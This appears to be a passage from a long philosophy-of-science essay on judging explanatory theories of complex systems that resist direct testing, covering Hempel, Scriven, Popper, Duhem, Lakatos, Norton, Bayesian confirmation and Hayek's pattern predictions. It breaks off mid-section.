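# How to judge explanatory theories of complex systems that cannot be directly tested

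## Explaining without predicting: what makes a theory untestable

An explanatory theory is an account of why a certain kind of thing happens. The usual way to judge one is to derive a prediction from it and check whether the prediction comes true. This often doesn't work for complex systems, such as economies or animal populations, which have many interacting parts. A theory may explain past events well without predicting what will happen next. Or it may make a definite prediction about something nobody can observe, such as how AI systems more capable than any that exist would behave. Philosophers and scientists have proposed several other ways of judging such theories, but they disagree about how much each is worth.

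Natural selection is the standard example of a theory that explains without forecasting. Organisms vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and the variants that survive and reproduce best in their surroundings become more common. This explains why living things suit the places they live in, but it does not let anyone work out which species will exist a million years from now. Leconte's *The predictive capacity of biological theories* quotes the biologist Ernst Mayr, who made the point with the reptiles of the Permian period, more than 250 million years ago. Nobody looking at them then would have guessed that most of the flourishing groups would die out, or that one of the least distinguished branches would give rise to the mammals.

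Supply and demand works in much the same way. If sellers offer more of a good and demand stays the same, the price falls. A trader who understands this perfectly still cannot predict next month's cotton price, because it depends on the weather, other traders' plans and many other things the trader does not know.

### The symmetry thesis and Scriven's objection

One response is that theories used in this way do not fully explain anything. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, treated an explanation as an argument whose premises are general laws and statements of the particular circumstances, and whose conclusion describes the event. Their first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The glass warms and expands first, leaving more room for the mercury, so the column briefly drops. It rises once the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more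 than glass does. The laws of thermal expansion, together with the fact that someone put a glass tube of mercury into hot water, logically imply the drop and the rise.

But anyone who had those premises beforehand could have predicted the drop and the rise. This illustrates the symmetry thesis, which holds that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether the event or the argument comes first. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction, had someone assembled it before the event.

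Hempel and Oppenheim applied the standard to economics. In the fall of 1946 cotton prices fell so sharply that the exchanges in New York, New Orleans and Chicago suspended trading. Newspapers blamed a large speculator in New Orleans who had started selling, and smaller speculators who panicked and followed. Hempel and Oppenheim pointed out that this explanation relies on some form of the law of supply and demand, and on regularities in how people protect their economic position. Nobody could state those laws precisely enough to deduce the crash from them, so the two called the explanation incomplete.

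In 1959 the philosopher Michael Scriven attacked the thesis, using evolutionary biology as his main example. As Leconte presents the argument, fitness is a relation between an organism and its environment, so nobody can predict which organisms will do well without foreseeing how environments will change, which nobody can do. Once the change has been recorded, however, a biologist can explain satisfactorily why one group flourished and another vanished.

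Scriven also gave a medical example, which Salmon recounts in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*. Paresis is a late form of syphilis, and only people with untreated syphilis get it. When a patient develops paresis, the untreated syphilis explains it. Yet only about 25% of people with latent untreated syphilis develop paresis, so the right prediction for any one of them is that they will not.

Hempel rejected both examples in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*. On paresis, he answered that a necessary condition is not an explanation. Only ticket holders can win the Irish sweepstakes, but nobody thinks buying a ticket explains a win. On evolution, he separated the *story* of what lived when, which explains nothing, from the *theory* of mutation and selection. That theory accounts for the extinction of the dinosaurs only when combined with many further hypotheses about their surroundings and competitors.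 If those hypotheses were specific enough to make the extinction probable, one could also have used them to predict it with the same probability.

Scriven and Hempel disagree less about biology than they seem to. Both accept that the forecast fails because we don't know enough about the circumstances, but they disagree about whether an account with those gaps is a complete explanation. For Scriven, "the radiator burst because the car stood outside without antifreeze on a freezing night" is complete, and the law that water expands as it freezes is needed only to justify the explanation if someone doubts it. For Hempel, the law is a missing part of the explanation. Salmon concludes that the symmetry thesis survives Scriven's objections where the laws are strict enough for deduction, the only case the 1948 paper covered, but that paresis is a telling counterexample once the thesis is extended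 to statistical explanations. Since almost nothing in biology or economics follows by strict deduction, Salmon in effect grants most of what Scriven wanted for the theories discussed here.

The converse claim, that every good prediction is also an explanation, is even harder to defend. A falling barometer can be used to predict a storm but does not explain it. Sailors predicted the tides from the moon long before Newton explained them. So a record of successful forecasts does not show that anyone understands the system.

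Prediction still matters to explanation. Douglas, in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, complains that philosophers of explanation went on to neglect prediction for some forty years, and argues that explanations are tools for generating new predictions, without reviving the symmetry thesis. Kochanski (1973), in *Conditions and Limitations of Prediction-Making in Biology*, accepts that evolutionary events are unpredictable but holds that evolutionary theory has potential predictive power. On this view, biology and physics differ mainly in how much weight they give to forecasting particular events.

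### Four meanings of "untestable"

Critics who call a theory untestable may have any of four quite different complaints in mind.

A theory is untestable if no observation could contradict it. Young-earth creationists hold that the universe is only a few thousand years old, but astronomers can see stars so distant that, on standard physics, their light must have been travelling for longer than that. Some creationists reply that the light was created already on its way to us. The amended theory fits any starlight, and Lutz (2025), in *Intelligent Design, Testability, and Heuristics*, concludes that the amendment has made it untestable.

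A theory can be testable without strictly forbidding any observation. The hypothesis that a coin lands heads 70% of the time does not rule out any sequence of tosses, but it makes some sequences far more probable than others, and that is enough for a test. Lutz therefore counts a theory as testable if it is falsifiable, meaning that it rules out at least one possible observation, or if it changes the probability of at least one. Forbidding nothing is a serious flaw only in a theory that does neither.

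Either way, the verdict depends on auxiliary assumptions, the further assumptions (here, standard physics) needed to derive a prediction from a theory. If people could choose these freely, they could make any theory testable, for instance by adding "if this theory is true, it will rain in the Sahara in exactly one year". Lutz therefore requires the auxiliary assumptions to be well confirmed.

*Its predictions are too coarse to check easily.* Suppose frost destroys part of the cotton crop. The theory of supply and demand implies that cotton will cost more than it otherwise would have. This prediction gives no figure or date, and it compares the actual price with one that nobody will ever observe. If several mills close in the same month, the price may even fall without contradicting the theory. But the theory does rule out a market where crop failures regularly push prices down while demand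 holds steady. Checking it takes many cases, or one case in which very little else changed. The economist Friedrich Hayek defended predictions of this sort, which he called pattern predictions.

Some theories are untestable because we cannot yet reach what they describe. The hypothesis that microbes live in the ocean beneath the ice of Europa, one of Jupiter's moons, is clear, and living cells in a sample of the water would confirm it, but nobody can yet fetch a sample. Kragh (2012), in *Criteria of Science, Cosmology, and Lessons of History*, observes that nearly all scientists demand testability but disagree about what it means. Some want a test that is possible with the instruments of today or the foreseeable future, while others accept one that is possible in principle. Kragh also asks how early in a theory's life anyone may fairly insist on a test, and whether an easily tested theory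 that explains little should always be preferred to an untestable one that explains a lot, but offers no general rule for either question.

*The decisive test would come too late to be useful.* Scriven discussed a bridge that collapsed from metal fatigue. Investigators could rule out overloading and outside damage, so the collapse itself showed that the fatigue had been severe enough to bring the bridge down. Hempel called such explanations self-evidencing, because the event they explain is an indispensable part of the evidence for them, and he saw nothing wrong with that when the explanation is given after the event. If an engineer had said the day before that fatigue had weakened the bridge so badly that the next full load of traffic would destroy it, the claim would have been precise and falsifiable. It could have been tested without new technology by letting the traffic cross, but nobody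 would run that test to decide whether to close the bridge.

These complaints call for different remedies, and several can apply to the same theory. A spacecraft with a drill would help with Europa, and better statistics would help with cotton. Neither would help with the theory that light was created in transit, because the problem is in the theory's content. For the bridge, people have to rely on indirect evidence collected beforehand, so they need to decide how much weight to give each piece.

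### Bayes' theorem and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' theorem is the rule of probability that answers this. Write $P(H)$ for the probability of a hypothesis before some piece of evidence $E$ comes in (the prior probability), and $P(H\mid E)$ for its probability afterwards. Then

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

An equivalent form, in terms of odds, is easier to use:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not-}H\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not-}H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not-}H)}$$

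The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose 1 in 10 bridges of this age and design has dangerous fatigue. An ultrasonic scan gives a warning for 80% of the dangerous bridges and, mistakenly, for 20% of the sound ones. The scan of the engineer's bridge gives a warning, so the likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. The prior odds were 1 to 9, so the new odds are 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31%. Among 1,000 such bridges, 80 dangerous ones and 180 sound ones would trigger the warning, and 80 out of 260 is also 31%. Had the scan been clear, the ratio would have been 20/80 and the probability would have dropped to just under 3%. As Lutz notes, a theory that makes one observation more probable must make some other observation less probable, so a test that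 could have supported a theory could also have counted against it.

The likelihood ratio also makes the paresis example less puzzling. The probability of paresis is 0.25 given untreated syphilis and zero given no syphilis. A doctor should therefore predict that a patient with untreated syphilis will not develop paresis, but can be certain that a patient with paresis had syphilis, because the ratio of the two probabilities is infinite. This does not settle the dispute between Scriven and Hempel over whether the syphilis *explains* the paresis. But it shows that a hypothesis can gain strong support from an event it made improbable, if the alternatives made the event even less probable.

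For a theory that forbids nothing, the likelihood ratio is 1 whatever happens, and the probability never moves.

In practice, prior probabilities are hard to find. A bridge belongs to a large class with a known failure rate, but most theories do not. Lutz reports that, according to the philosopher Elliott Sober, scientists often know how probable a theory makes an observation but don't know the theory's prior probability. Sober therefore tests two specific theories against each other by asking which made the observation more probable. This needs no priors, but it only compares the two theories, and both may be false.

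Natural selection does fairly well by this method, even though it cannot be used to predict which species will evolve next. Leconte describes populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* that started from one ancestral population and lived under the same selective pressure for two decades, or about 30,000 generations. They evolved in parallel, in both their traits and their genes. Leconte, following the philosopher Rasmus Grønfeldt Winther, counts this parallel evolution as a surprising prediction of natural selection, because theories of evolution that leave selection out could not have explained it.

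### Whether a theory is scientific and whether it is true

Arguments about testability often confuse whether a theory is scientific with whether we should believe it. Karl Popper's criterion, that a scientific theory must be one that experience could refute, addresses only the first question. Lutz keeps the two questions separate and treats testability as a necessary condition for being scientific, so a theory can be testable and still be wrong.

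The philosopher Larry Laudan maintained that young-earth creationism is falsifiable and that the evidence has falsified it, but the philosopher Michael Ruse disputed this. Lutz finds both right in some respect, since the answer depends on the auxiliary assumptions. Combined with standard physics, the theory is testable and false, but no observation can refute it if its defenders give up standard physics to save it.

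An untestable statement may still be true. Bertrand Russell imagined that the world sprang into being five minutes ago. If it came with memories and fossils already in place, no observation could count against the idea, which Russell called "logically tenable, but uninteresting". The lack of a test has no bearing on whether the idea is true.

The difference between the questions has practical consequences for the Europa hypothesis and the engineer's warning. Both are respectable scientific claims by Popper's standard, but that doesn't tell us whether there are microbes under the ice or whether the bridge will hold. Knowing that nobody can test the warning before the traffic arrives doesn't help a council decide whether to close the bridge. The council needs a probability, and 31% is more than enough to justify closing it.

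## How refutation works, and what complexity does to it

Popper would not have given the council a probability, because he held that evidence can never show a general theory to be true, or even probable, and can only show that it is false. He started from a problem with induction, the inference of general laws or future events from observed cases. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume had pointed out that every such inference assumes the future will resemble the past. The only evidence for that assumption is that it has held so far, so the argument for it is circular. The philosopher John Norton recounts in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism* how Bertrand Russell and Hans Reichenbach accepted Hume's point but kept looking for a way to save induction. Popper gave up on induction and tried to describe science using deduction alone.

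### From a universal law to its rejection

Take the claim that all metals expand when heated. This is a universal statement, covering every piece of metal anywhere, so no number of expanding rods can prove it. A test also needs initial conditions, which are statements about a particular case: this rod is plutonium, and a technician has heated it from 350 to 400°C. The law and the initial conditions together imply a prediction, that the rod is now longer. The technician measures it and reports that it is shorter. (Pure plutonium really does shrink in this temperature range.)

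The final step uses *modus tollens*, the rule that if one statement implies another and the second is false, the first is false too. With $T$ for the law, $C$ for the initial conditions and $O$ for the prediction:

$$(T \wedge C)\rightarrow O,\qquad \neg O,\qquad\text{therefore}\quad \neg(T \wedge C)$$

If nobody doubts that the rod was plutonium and that it got hotter, its shrinking is enough to refute the law, although even a thousand expanding rods could not have proved it.

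The logic of refutation is valid, but the observation report it relies on can be wrong, because instruments fail and people misread them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper held that every test has to stop at some report that researchers decide to accept, and he compared this decision to a jury's verdict. The jury follows rules and hears evidence, and the court then treats its verdict as fact, though a later court may overturn it. Popper also required a reproducible effect, not a single odd reading. Buchholz and Raidl (2022), in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, note that he never specified what makes an effect reproducible.

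Some theories are easier to refute than others. Popper compared two guesses about a law of nature, that its graph is a straight line and that it is a parabola. Some straight line passes through any two points, so refuting the first guess takes at least three measurements. Refuting the second takes at least four, because a parabola has one more adjustable number (and includes the straight line as a special case). Popper therefore equated simplicity with a high degree of falsifiability, and advised scientists to replace a refuted hypothesis with the simplest one that fits the evidence. Models of complex systems tend to do badly by this measure. A polynomial with twenty adjustable coefficients can fit twenty years of annual cotton prices exactly, whatever the prices were, so the fit does not test the model.

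Popper said that passing a severe test corroborates a theory. A test is severe if the prediction would have seemed unlikely to anyone who did not hold the theory. His model was Einstein's prediction that the sun's gravity bends starlight, which Arthur Eddington's expeditions confirmed in 1919. Corroboration is a record of the tests a theory has survived. Popper did not treat it as a probability, because choosing theories for their high probability would favor those that say very little. "Cotton will fall by 3 to 4% next month" is less probable than "cotton will fall next month", since the first cannot be true unless the second is. But the first is the better scientific claim, because it rules out more.

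Popper recognized the objection that a determined defender can always save a theory from refutation. A defender of the law about metals, for example, could redefine "metal" to exclude plutonium. Popper granted that logic permits this, but proposed a methodological rule against it. A new auxiliary assumption is acceptable only if it makes the whole system easier to refute, for instance by leading to a new test. Otherwise it is *ad hoc*, meaning that it serves only to save the theory.

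The rule allows some rescues. In the 1840s Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. If they were right, the planet should be visible in a particular part of the sky, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin looked there and found Neptune.

### Duhem's problem

The technician with the plutonium rod assumed more than a law and two facts about the rod. The gauge had to work properly at 400°C, and the rod must not have lost material through corrosion. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that this is always so in physics. A failed prediction shows that there is an error somewhere among the propositions behind it, but "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us". In symbols, the test is of

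$$(T \wedge A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n)\rightarrow O$$

where the $A$s are the auxiliary assumptions, including the initial conditions. If $O$ is false, at least one item in the bracket is false, and it need not be $T$. The American philosopher W. V. Quine went further and wrote that any statement "can be held true come what may" if we change enough of the others.

This is only a minor problem with the rod, because the technician can test the gauge on a block of known length and weigh the rod before and after. But someone predicting how a bad harvest will affect the price of cotton has to make assumptions about warehouse stocks, foreign crops, mills' orders, rival fibres and government policy, none of which they can hold constant.

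Bayes' theorem offers a way to divide the blame for a failed prediction between a theory and the assumptions used to test it. The philosopher Jon Dorling published the method in 1979 and gave a simpler version in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982). His example was the moon, whose motion appeared to be slowly speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace had calculated that Newton's theory explained this, and astronomers counted it a triumph. Adams later corrected a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the theory no longer gave the observed figure. Astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment. They kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that tidal friction and similar influences were too small to matter.

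Dorling argued that this apparent dogmatism was rational. Suppose an astronomer gives the theory a prior probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary assumption 0.6, and treats the two as independent. If both hold, the unwelcome result cannot happen. If the auxiliary fails, some poorly understood disturbance is at work and the result has a probability of 0.5, whether or not the theory is true. If only the theory fails, the probability is 0.05, because few rival theories could account for the result either.

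| | Prior | Probability of the result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory and auxiliary both true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Theory true, auxiliary false | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Theory false, auxiliary true | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| Both false | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

The products add up to 0.203, the total probability of the result. The theory is true in the first two rows, so its new probability is 0.18/0.203, or about 0.89. The auxiliary is true in the first and third rows, so its new probability is 0.003/0.203, or about 0.015. The observation contradicts the two together, yet it lowers the theory's probability by only about one percentage point and leaves the auxiliary almost certainly false. Dorling assumed the result was fifty times as probable if the auxiliary was false as if only the theory was false, rather than ten times as here, and got 0.897 for the theory and 0.003 for the auxiliary.

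The theory is protected mainly because its rivals explain the result so badly. Dorling showed that its higher starting probability matters less than it seems to. When the auxiliary assumption starts at 0.99 and the theory still starts at 0.9, his figures leave the theory at 0.75 and the auxiliary at about 0.17, so the auxiliary loses far more probability even though it started higher.

In the table's version of the case, raising the auxiliary's prior to 0.99 lowers the theory's probability to about 0.45. If the rivals instead get a good explanation of the result, so that the 0.05 becomes 0.5, the theory's probability falls only to 0.78. With both changes, it falls to 0.08. So a refutation does most damage when people have checked the auxiliary assumptions thoroughly *and* a plausible rival led them to expect the result.

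Complex systems usually fail the first of these conditions. The single auxiliary in the table could stand for ten independent assumptions, each 95% probable, since the probability that all ten are true is $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.6. After the unwelcome result, at least one of the ten is almost certainly false, but the probability of each has only dropped from 95% to about 88%. The theory survives, and the result doesn't show which assumption to fix.

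The second condition is easier to meet. Dorling thought that in the social sciences people can generally find plausible rivals that straight away predict the result that counts against a theory. Marx predicted that workers' living standards under capitalism would fall in the long run, and they rose. Almost every other theory had led people to expect a rise, so on Dorling's analysis the failed prediction seriously damaged Marx's theory. A rival invented afterwards to fit the result should count for less, since it will usually deserve a low prior.

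In *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (1996) objects that none of this solves Duhem's problem. If the figures for the theory and the auxiliary are swapped, the same theorem counts against the theory instead, so the problem becomes which figures are right. A prior of 0.9 for Newton's theory also leaves only 0.1 for all the alternatives combined, including those nobody has thought of yet. Mayo would separate two conclusions that the calculation does not distinguish. If nobody has yet ruled out an error in the auxiliary, that is reason enough not to reject the theory. But concluding that the auxiliary is false takes positive evidence, such as a separate severe test showing that the tides do have this effect.

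I think Mayo is right that the arithmetic cannot find the error.

 It does show which facts would matter, namely how well people have tested the auxiliaries and how well the rivals explain the result.

Popper's answer was close to Mayo's. He agreed that a test bears on a whole system of assumptions, but said scientists can test the auxiliary assumptions separately and then provisionally accept them. They can also compare two systems of assumptions that differ in a single hypothesis. If one passes a test that the other fails, the failure is probably due to that difference. This is good advice in a laboratory, but in an economy the separate tests need auxiliary assumptions of their own, and nobody can run the same year twice with one thing changed.

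### Hypotheses about probabilities

Many theories of complex systems only give probabilities for outcomes. No finite set of data can logically contradict them, just as no finite series of tosses can logically contradict the hypothesis that a coin lands heads 70% of the time. Buchholz and Raidl point out that Popper's account does not directly cover such hypotheses, because they are not universal statements.

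Popper replied with another rule of method, that scientists should agree to treat extremely improbable deviations as if the hypothesis forbade them, provided that they can reproduce the deviation. The probability of 40 or fewer heads in 100 tosses of that coin is about 1 in 2 billion, so under any sensible rule researchers would reject the hypothesis. They must choose beforehand which outcomes would lead them to reject it, because every exact sequence of 100 tosses is very improbable, and someone who picked one afterwards could "refute" anything.

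The rule also depends on the auxiliary assumption that the tosses are independent. Suppose instead that all the tosses in each block of ten land the same way. The 100 tosses then provide only as much evidence as ten independent ones, and the probability of 40 or fewer heads rises to about 1 in 21. Cases in an epidemic are also correlated, as are house prices in neighbouring towns. A researcher who treats such data as independent may reject a true hypothesis with great confidence.

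### Popper on Darwinism

Popper applied his standard to natural selection in his 1974 intellectual autobiography and concluded that Darwinism was not a testable scientific theory but a "metaphysical research programme". Dolbeault (2024), in *Is Darwinism a Metaphysical Research Program?*, stresses that Popper meant only the mechanism of natural selection and did not dispute that living species evolved from earlier ones. Popper also did not mean "metaphysical" as an insult. He thought natural selection was better than any other account of evolution and helped biologists see which problems to work on and what a good solution would look like. His example was bacteria adapting to penicillin.

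Popper's main argument was a thought experiment. Suppose we found that life on Mars consisted of exactly three species of bacteria. This would not refute Darwinism, because a Darwinian would say that only these three, among many mutants, were well enough adapted to survive. The same answer would work for one species, or for none. So the theory does not really predict that life will be varied. Popper accepted that it does predict gradual change, but so do some of its rivals. And if biologists measure how well adapted a species is by whether it survives, then explaining its survival by its adaptation is nearly circular.

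Four years later Popper announced a change of mind. NCSE, the US National Center for Science Education, quotes him as glad of "an opportunity to make a recantation". But he may have taken back little. According to Dolbeault, he now said that natural selection is testable if defined narrowly, leaving out sexual selection, in which a trait spreads because it attracts mates. On that definition it is also false as a complete account of evolution, since sexual selection happens. It remained very hard to test on the broad definition, which biologists use. *Popper's Shifting Appraisal of Evolutionary Theory* (Elgin and Sober, 2017) also concludes that he did not change his mind about the substance.

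The Mars argument is sound if a test must be able to contradict the theory outright. It is much weaker if a test only has to change the theory's probability, in which case the parallel evolution of *E. coli* could count in favour of natural selection. Dolbeault defends Popper by arguing that testability comes in degrees and that Popper's considered view was that the theory is "hardly testable", not "untestable". Popper also made an exception for some changes in the genes of a single species, which he thought biologists might predict. That exception covers much laboratory work on evolution.

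### Lakatos and series of theories

Imre Lakatos argued for judging a series of theories over time rather than one theory at a single moment. In his account, scientists work in research programmes. Each programme has a hard core of claims that its members have decided not to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they change when predictions fail. Each change produces a new theory in the series. A programme is progressive if the changes lead to new predictions and some of those come true. It is degenerating if the changes only explain away failures after the event.

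Newtonian astronomy provides an example of each. Postulating Neptune was progressive. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from Newtonian predictions, so Le Verrier again postulated an unseen planet, Vulcan, near the sun. The suggestion was reasonable, but nobody found Vulcan. Astronomers still did not abandon Newton's theory until general relativity explained Mercury's orbit and also predicted the bending of starlight. This fits Lakatos's view, as Buchholz and Raidl present it, that a hypothesis is falsified only when it is superseded by one that has more empirical content and agrees with the evidence.

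The standard suits complex systems in one respect, because it treats failed predictions as normal and assesses how people respond to them. But it sets no deadline, so a programme that has degenerated for thirty years may still recover. Mayo notes that Lakatos conceded that people can defend any hard core "progressively". The standard also requires new predictions that people can check, so a theory about something nobody can yet observe has little chance to show progress.

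Popperians reply that the good parts of Lakatos were already in Popper. Popper's rule against *ad hoc* rescue requires each change to a theory to bring new tests, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy confirms that he never expected scientists to drop a theory over one conflicting observation. Popperians reject Lakatos's hard core because people who decide in advance to protect a claim have stopped criticising it. Their reply is historically fair, but Lakatos does add the point that a theory with known failures may still be the best one available.

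### Norton's case against falsifiability

Norton (2025) makes a more fundamental objection than Lakatos, arguing in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* that Popper chose the wrong criterion. On Norton's view, good science differs from bad in how strongly the evidence supports it, which is a matter of degree and takes detailed knowledge of the field to assess.

Bad theories pass Popper's test of falsifiability too easily. Nineteenth-century flat-earthers drew the world as a disc centred on the North Pole. This puts the southern tips of Africa and South America much farther apart than they are on a globe, which sailors could check. Dowsers claim to find underground water by walking over it with a stick, and in 1986 a German ministry funded a test of 500 of them. Both theories are falsifiable, and the evidence against both is overwhelming.

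Some respectable claims fail the test of refutability. Cosmologists assume that the universe is roughly uniform on a large enough scale. If space is infinite, no observation can refute this, because whenever astronomers find an irregularity, someone can propose a larger scale. Observation alone also cannot refute the claim that there is an undiscovered chemical element between nitrogen and oxygen, because one would have to search everywhere, for all time. Chemists reject that claim by an inductive argument from atomic physics, which gives very strong grounds for thinking that the periodic table has no gap there.

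Norton thinks the criterion has done harm in evolutionary biology. In 2008 the US National Academy of Sciences published a defence of evolution that drew on fossils, DNA and the geographical distribution of species. Norton admires it as an inductive argument. But the publication defined science by testable explanations and predictions, and it featured *Tiktaalik*, a fossil fish with some features of land animals, prominently because biologists had predicted such a find. Norton considers this a distortion, since most of the evidence for evolution consists of traces of the past that nobody predicted.

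He does accept that falsifiability can help diagnose problems with a theory. If no observation could count against a theory, either it is no longer connected to experience or its defenders have been evading the evidence, and either is a good reason to examine it more closely.

A Popperian can answer much of this. Falsifiability was never supposed to show that a claim is true. The flat-earth theory has been refuted, and the fault lies with people who still defend it with excuses, which Popper's rules forbid. On evolution, Dolbeault reports that Popper counted palaeontology and the history of life as testable sciences. The discovery of *Tiktaalik* supports this view, because the researchers chose where to dig by working out which rocks were the right age, and they could have found nothing.

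Norton takes the harder objection from Wesley Salmon. Corroboration is a record of past tests. If induction is worthless, a theory's past successes give no reason to expect its next prediction to come true, and so no reason to rely on it when building a bridge. *Criticism of Salmon on Popper* (2010), published on a website for Popper's followers, answers that Salmon does not refute Popper's case against induction, and that belief in a regular world is itself a conjecture, which we may keep while it withstands criticism. That explains why someone may hold the belief, but not why it is safer to trust a well-tested bridge design than an untested one. Even Frederick, who credits Popper with solving Hume's problem, holds in *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction* (2020) that Popper did not solve this practical one.

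## Predicting patterns instead of particular outcomes

Hayek agreed with Popper that a scientific theory must rule something out. But he thought philosophers had taken their idea of science almost entirely from classical physics, and in *Degrees of Explanation* (1955) he warned that some of the procedures of physics might not suit other fields. He developed the point in *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* (1964), where he argued that people who cannot predict which event will happen can often still predict what kind, and that observation can contradict that prediction too.

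Hayek found such pattern predictions in physics as well. An astronomer who knows only that a comet is moving in the sun's gravity can predict that its path will be an ellipse, a parabola or a hyperbola. To work out which one, and where the comet will be next March, the astronomer also needs its position and speed. The more general prediction could still turn out to be wrong, because a comet that moved in a figure of eight would contradict it. Astronomers can usually get the measurements they need for a specific prediction, but economists and biologists usually cannot, however good their theory is.

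### Complexity and explanations of the principle

Hayek measured a phenomenon's complexity by the number of variables a model needs to reproduce all its typical features. Two bodies are enough for an orbit. Market competition needs many more elements because it has its usual effects only among a fairly large number of people, as Hayek noted in his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974). By this measure, there is no sharp border between the natural and the social sciences.

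A system with many parts can still be easy to predict. A litre of air contains more than $10^{22}$ molecules, but a physicist can predict its pressure from averages. Hayek, following the mathematician Warren Weaver, called such cases unorganized complexity. In organized complexity, the result also depends on how the parts connect, so averages are not enough. For example, we would learn little about thousands of computers from statistics on their behaviour unless we also knew their programs.

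The lecture uses a ball game between players of about equal skill to illustrate the difficulty. Someone who knew the state of every player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at each moment could probably predict the winner, but nobody can find these things out. However, a spectator who knows the rules of various games will soon recognise which one this is, and will then know what kinds of action to expect and what kinds not to.

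The spectator has what Hayek called an explanation of the principle, which describes how a kind of result comes about but lacks the details needed to derive any particular instance. Léon Walras's equations, which link the prices and quantities of all the goods in an economy, are a more elaborate example. Anyone with all the data the equations require could calculate every price, but Vilfredo Pareto, who helped to found this kind of theory, called it "absurd" to suppose that anyone could get all the data. Hayek thought the equations had some content even without the data, though not much.

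Popper took up the same idea in *The Rationality Principle* (1967), where he distinguished explaining a single event, such as the next lunar eclipse, from explaining why lunar eclipses happen at all. A model with a lamp for the sun and a small wooden earth and moon circling around is enough for the second task. It shows why lunar eclipses happen only at full moon, and why most full moons pass without one because the moon's orbit is tilted relative to the earth's. It doesn't give the date of the next eclipse. Popper thought social scientists can hardly ever explain or predict single events and nearly always work with rough models like this one.

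### What natural selection rules out

Hayek's favourite example was natural selection. He argued that the theory's content lies in what it forbids. Biologists would regard it as refuted, he said, if horses suddenly began to give birth to foals with wings, or if people cut off a hind paw in generation after generation of dogs and puppies were then born without that paw.

This partly answers Popper's thought experiment about Mars. Popper asked how many species the theory would lead us to expect, and found that it allowed any number. Hayek asked what changes the theory allows from one generation to the next, and it is much stricter about those. The dog example depends on an auxiliary assumption about heredity. Darwin himself believed that animals can pass on some traits they acquire during their lives, so natural selection alone does not rule out the three-legged puppies. In the 1880s the biologist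 August Weismann tried a similar experiment on mice. He cut off their tails for five generations, and all 901 young had normal tails.

In a passage that the economist Don Boudreaux quotes in *Quotation of the Day* (2017), Hayek argued that negative predictions, such as "no winged foals", differ from positive ones only in degree. "The moon will not be full tomorrow" is a prediction, just as the exact second of the next full moon is. A traveller may care more about learning that a route has no water than about anything it does have. Boudreaux adds that much of an economist's practical work is negative in this way, like following a quack doctor to warn patients that the cures won't work.

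### The price Hayek accepted

Theories of complex systems still rule out less than Popper wanted. Hayek accepted that testability falls as science moves into more complex subjects, and called this "the price we have to pay". Telles (2024), in *Friedrich A. Hayek, Karl R. Popper, and the Epistemic Role of Fallible Knowledge*, quotes his warning that no crucial experiment will decide between rival theories, and that bad theories will disappear slowly, at a rate that depends partly on how persuasive their defenders are. Hayek also warned that there will be "no safeguards even against sheer quackery", and the only precaution he could suggest was to stay aware of the danger.

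Hayek accepted this drawback because a stricter standard leads people to build theories out of whatever they can measure, which does not produce better theories of complex systems. His example in the Nobel lecture was unemployment. The leading theory held that total employment depends on total spending, and it had good statistical support because both totals are measurable. Hayek thought it was false. He believed extensive unemployment came from a mismatch between the goods people wanted to buy and the industries where workers and other resources were. Nobody can measure that mismatch, because nobody knows which prices and wages would remove it. Hayek preferred "true but imperfect knowledge" to exact knowledge that was probably false.

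Hayek also thought imperfect knowledge was enough for many practical purposes. Gardeners cannot control how each plant grows, but they can provide good conditions for growth, and he wanted governments to treat society the same way.

The unemployment example is a little troubling because Hayek preferred his own explanation to one with stronger statistical support. He did so largely because the steps of his explanation rested on everyday experience, and he expected few people who followed them to object. He did say that it would be refuted if a general rise in wages caused no unemployment while the money supply stayed constant. But if nobody can measure the mismatch, a defender can blame it for almost any spell of unemployment.

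It is also not clear that complexity always forces people to accept vaguer theories. Moldoveanu, introducing a reprint of *The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, points to chaos theory, which took off shortly after Hayek finished the essay. It deals with systems in which tiny differences at the start grow until they ruin any long-range forecast. A simple equation for an animal population behaves like this:

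$$x_{n+1}=r\,x_n(1-x_n)$$

Here $x_n$ is the population in year $n$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $r$ is a growth rate. When $r$ is 4, a small error in the first count roughly doubles each year on average, so an error of one in a million makes the forecast useless after about twenty years. The equation still predicts the pattern very precisely. When $r$ is between 1 and 3, the population settles at a steady level. Just above 3 it alternates between high and low years, and chaos begins at about 3.57. An experimenter who could vary the growth rate could put those figures to the strict kind of test Popper wanted.

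Moldoveanu therefore doubts that anyone has to loosen Popper's standard if researchers are willing to change which quantities they try to predict. The equation also shows that forecasts can fail even in a system with one variable, which Hayek would have counted as simple. But economists rarely have an equation this reliable, so Moldoveanu's argument is more useful to physicists than to economists.

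### How much a weak prediction is worth

Suppose an economist describes markets by ten yes-or-no features. One is whether the government holds the price below what buyers would otherwise pay, and another is whether sellers have piles of unsold goods. The economist's theory is that these two features never occur together.

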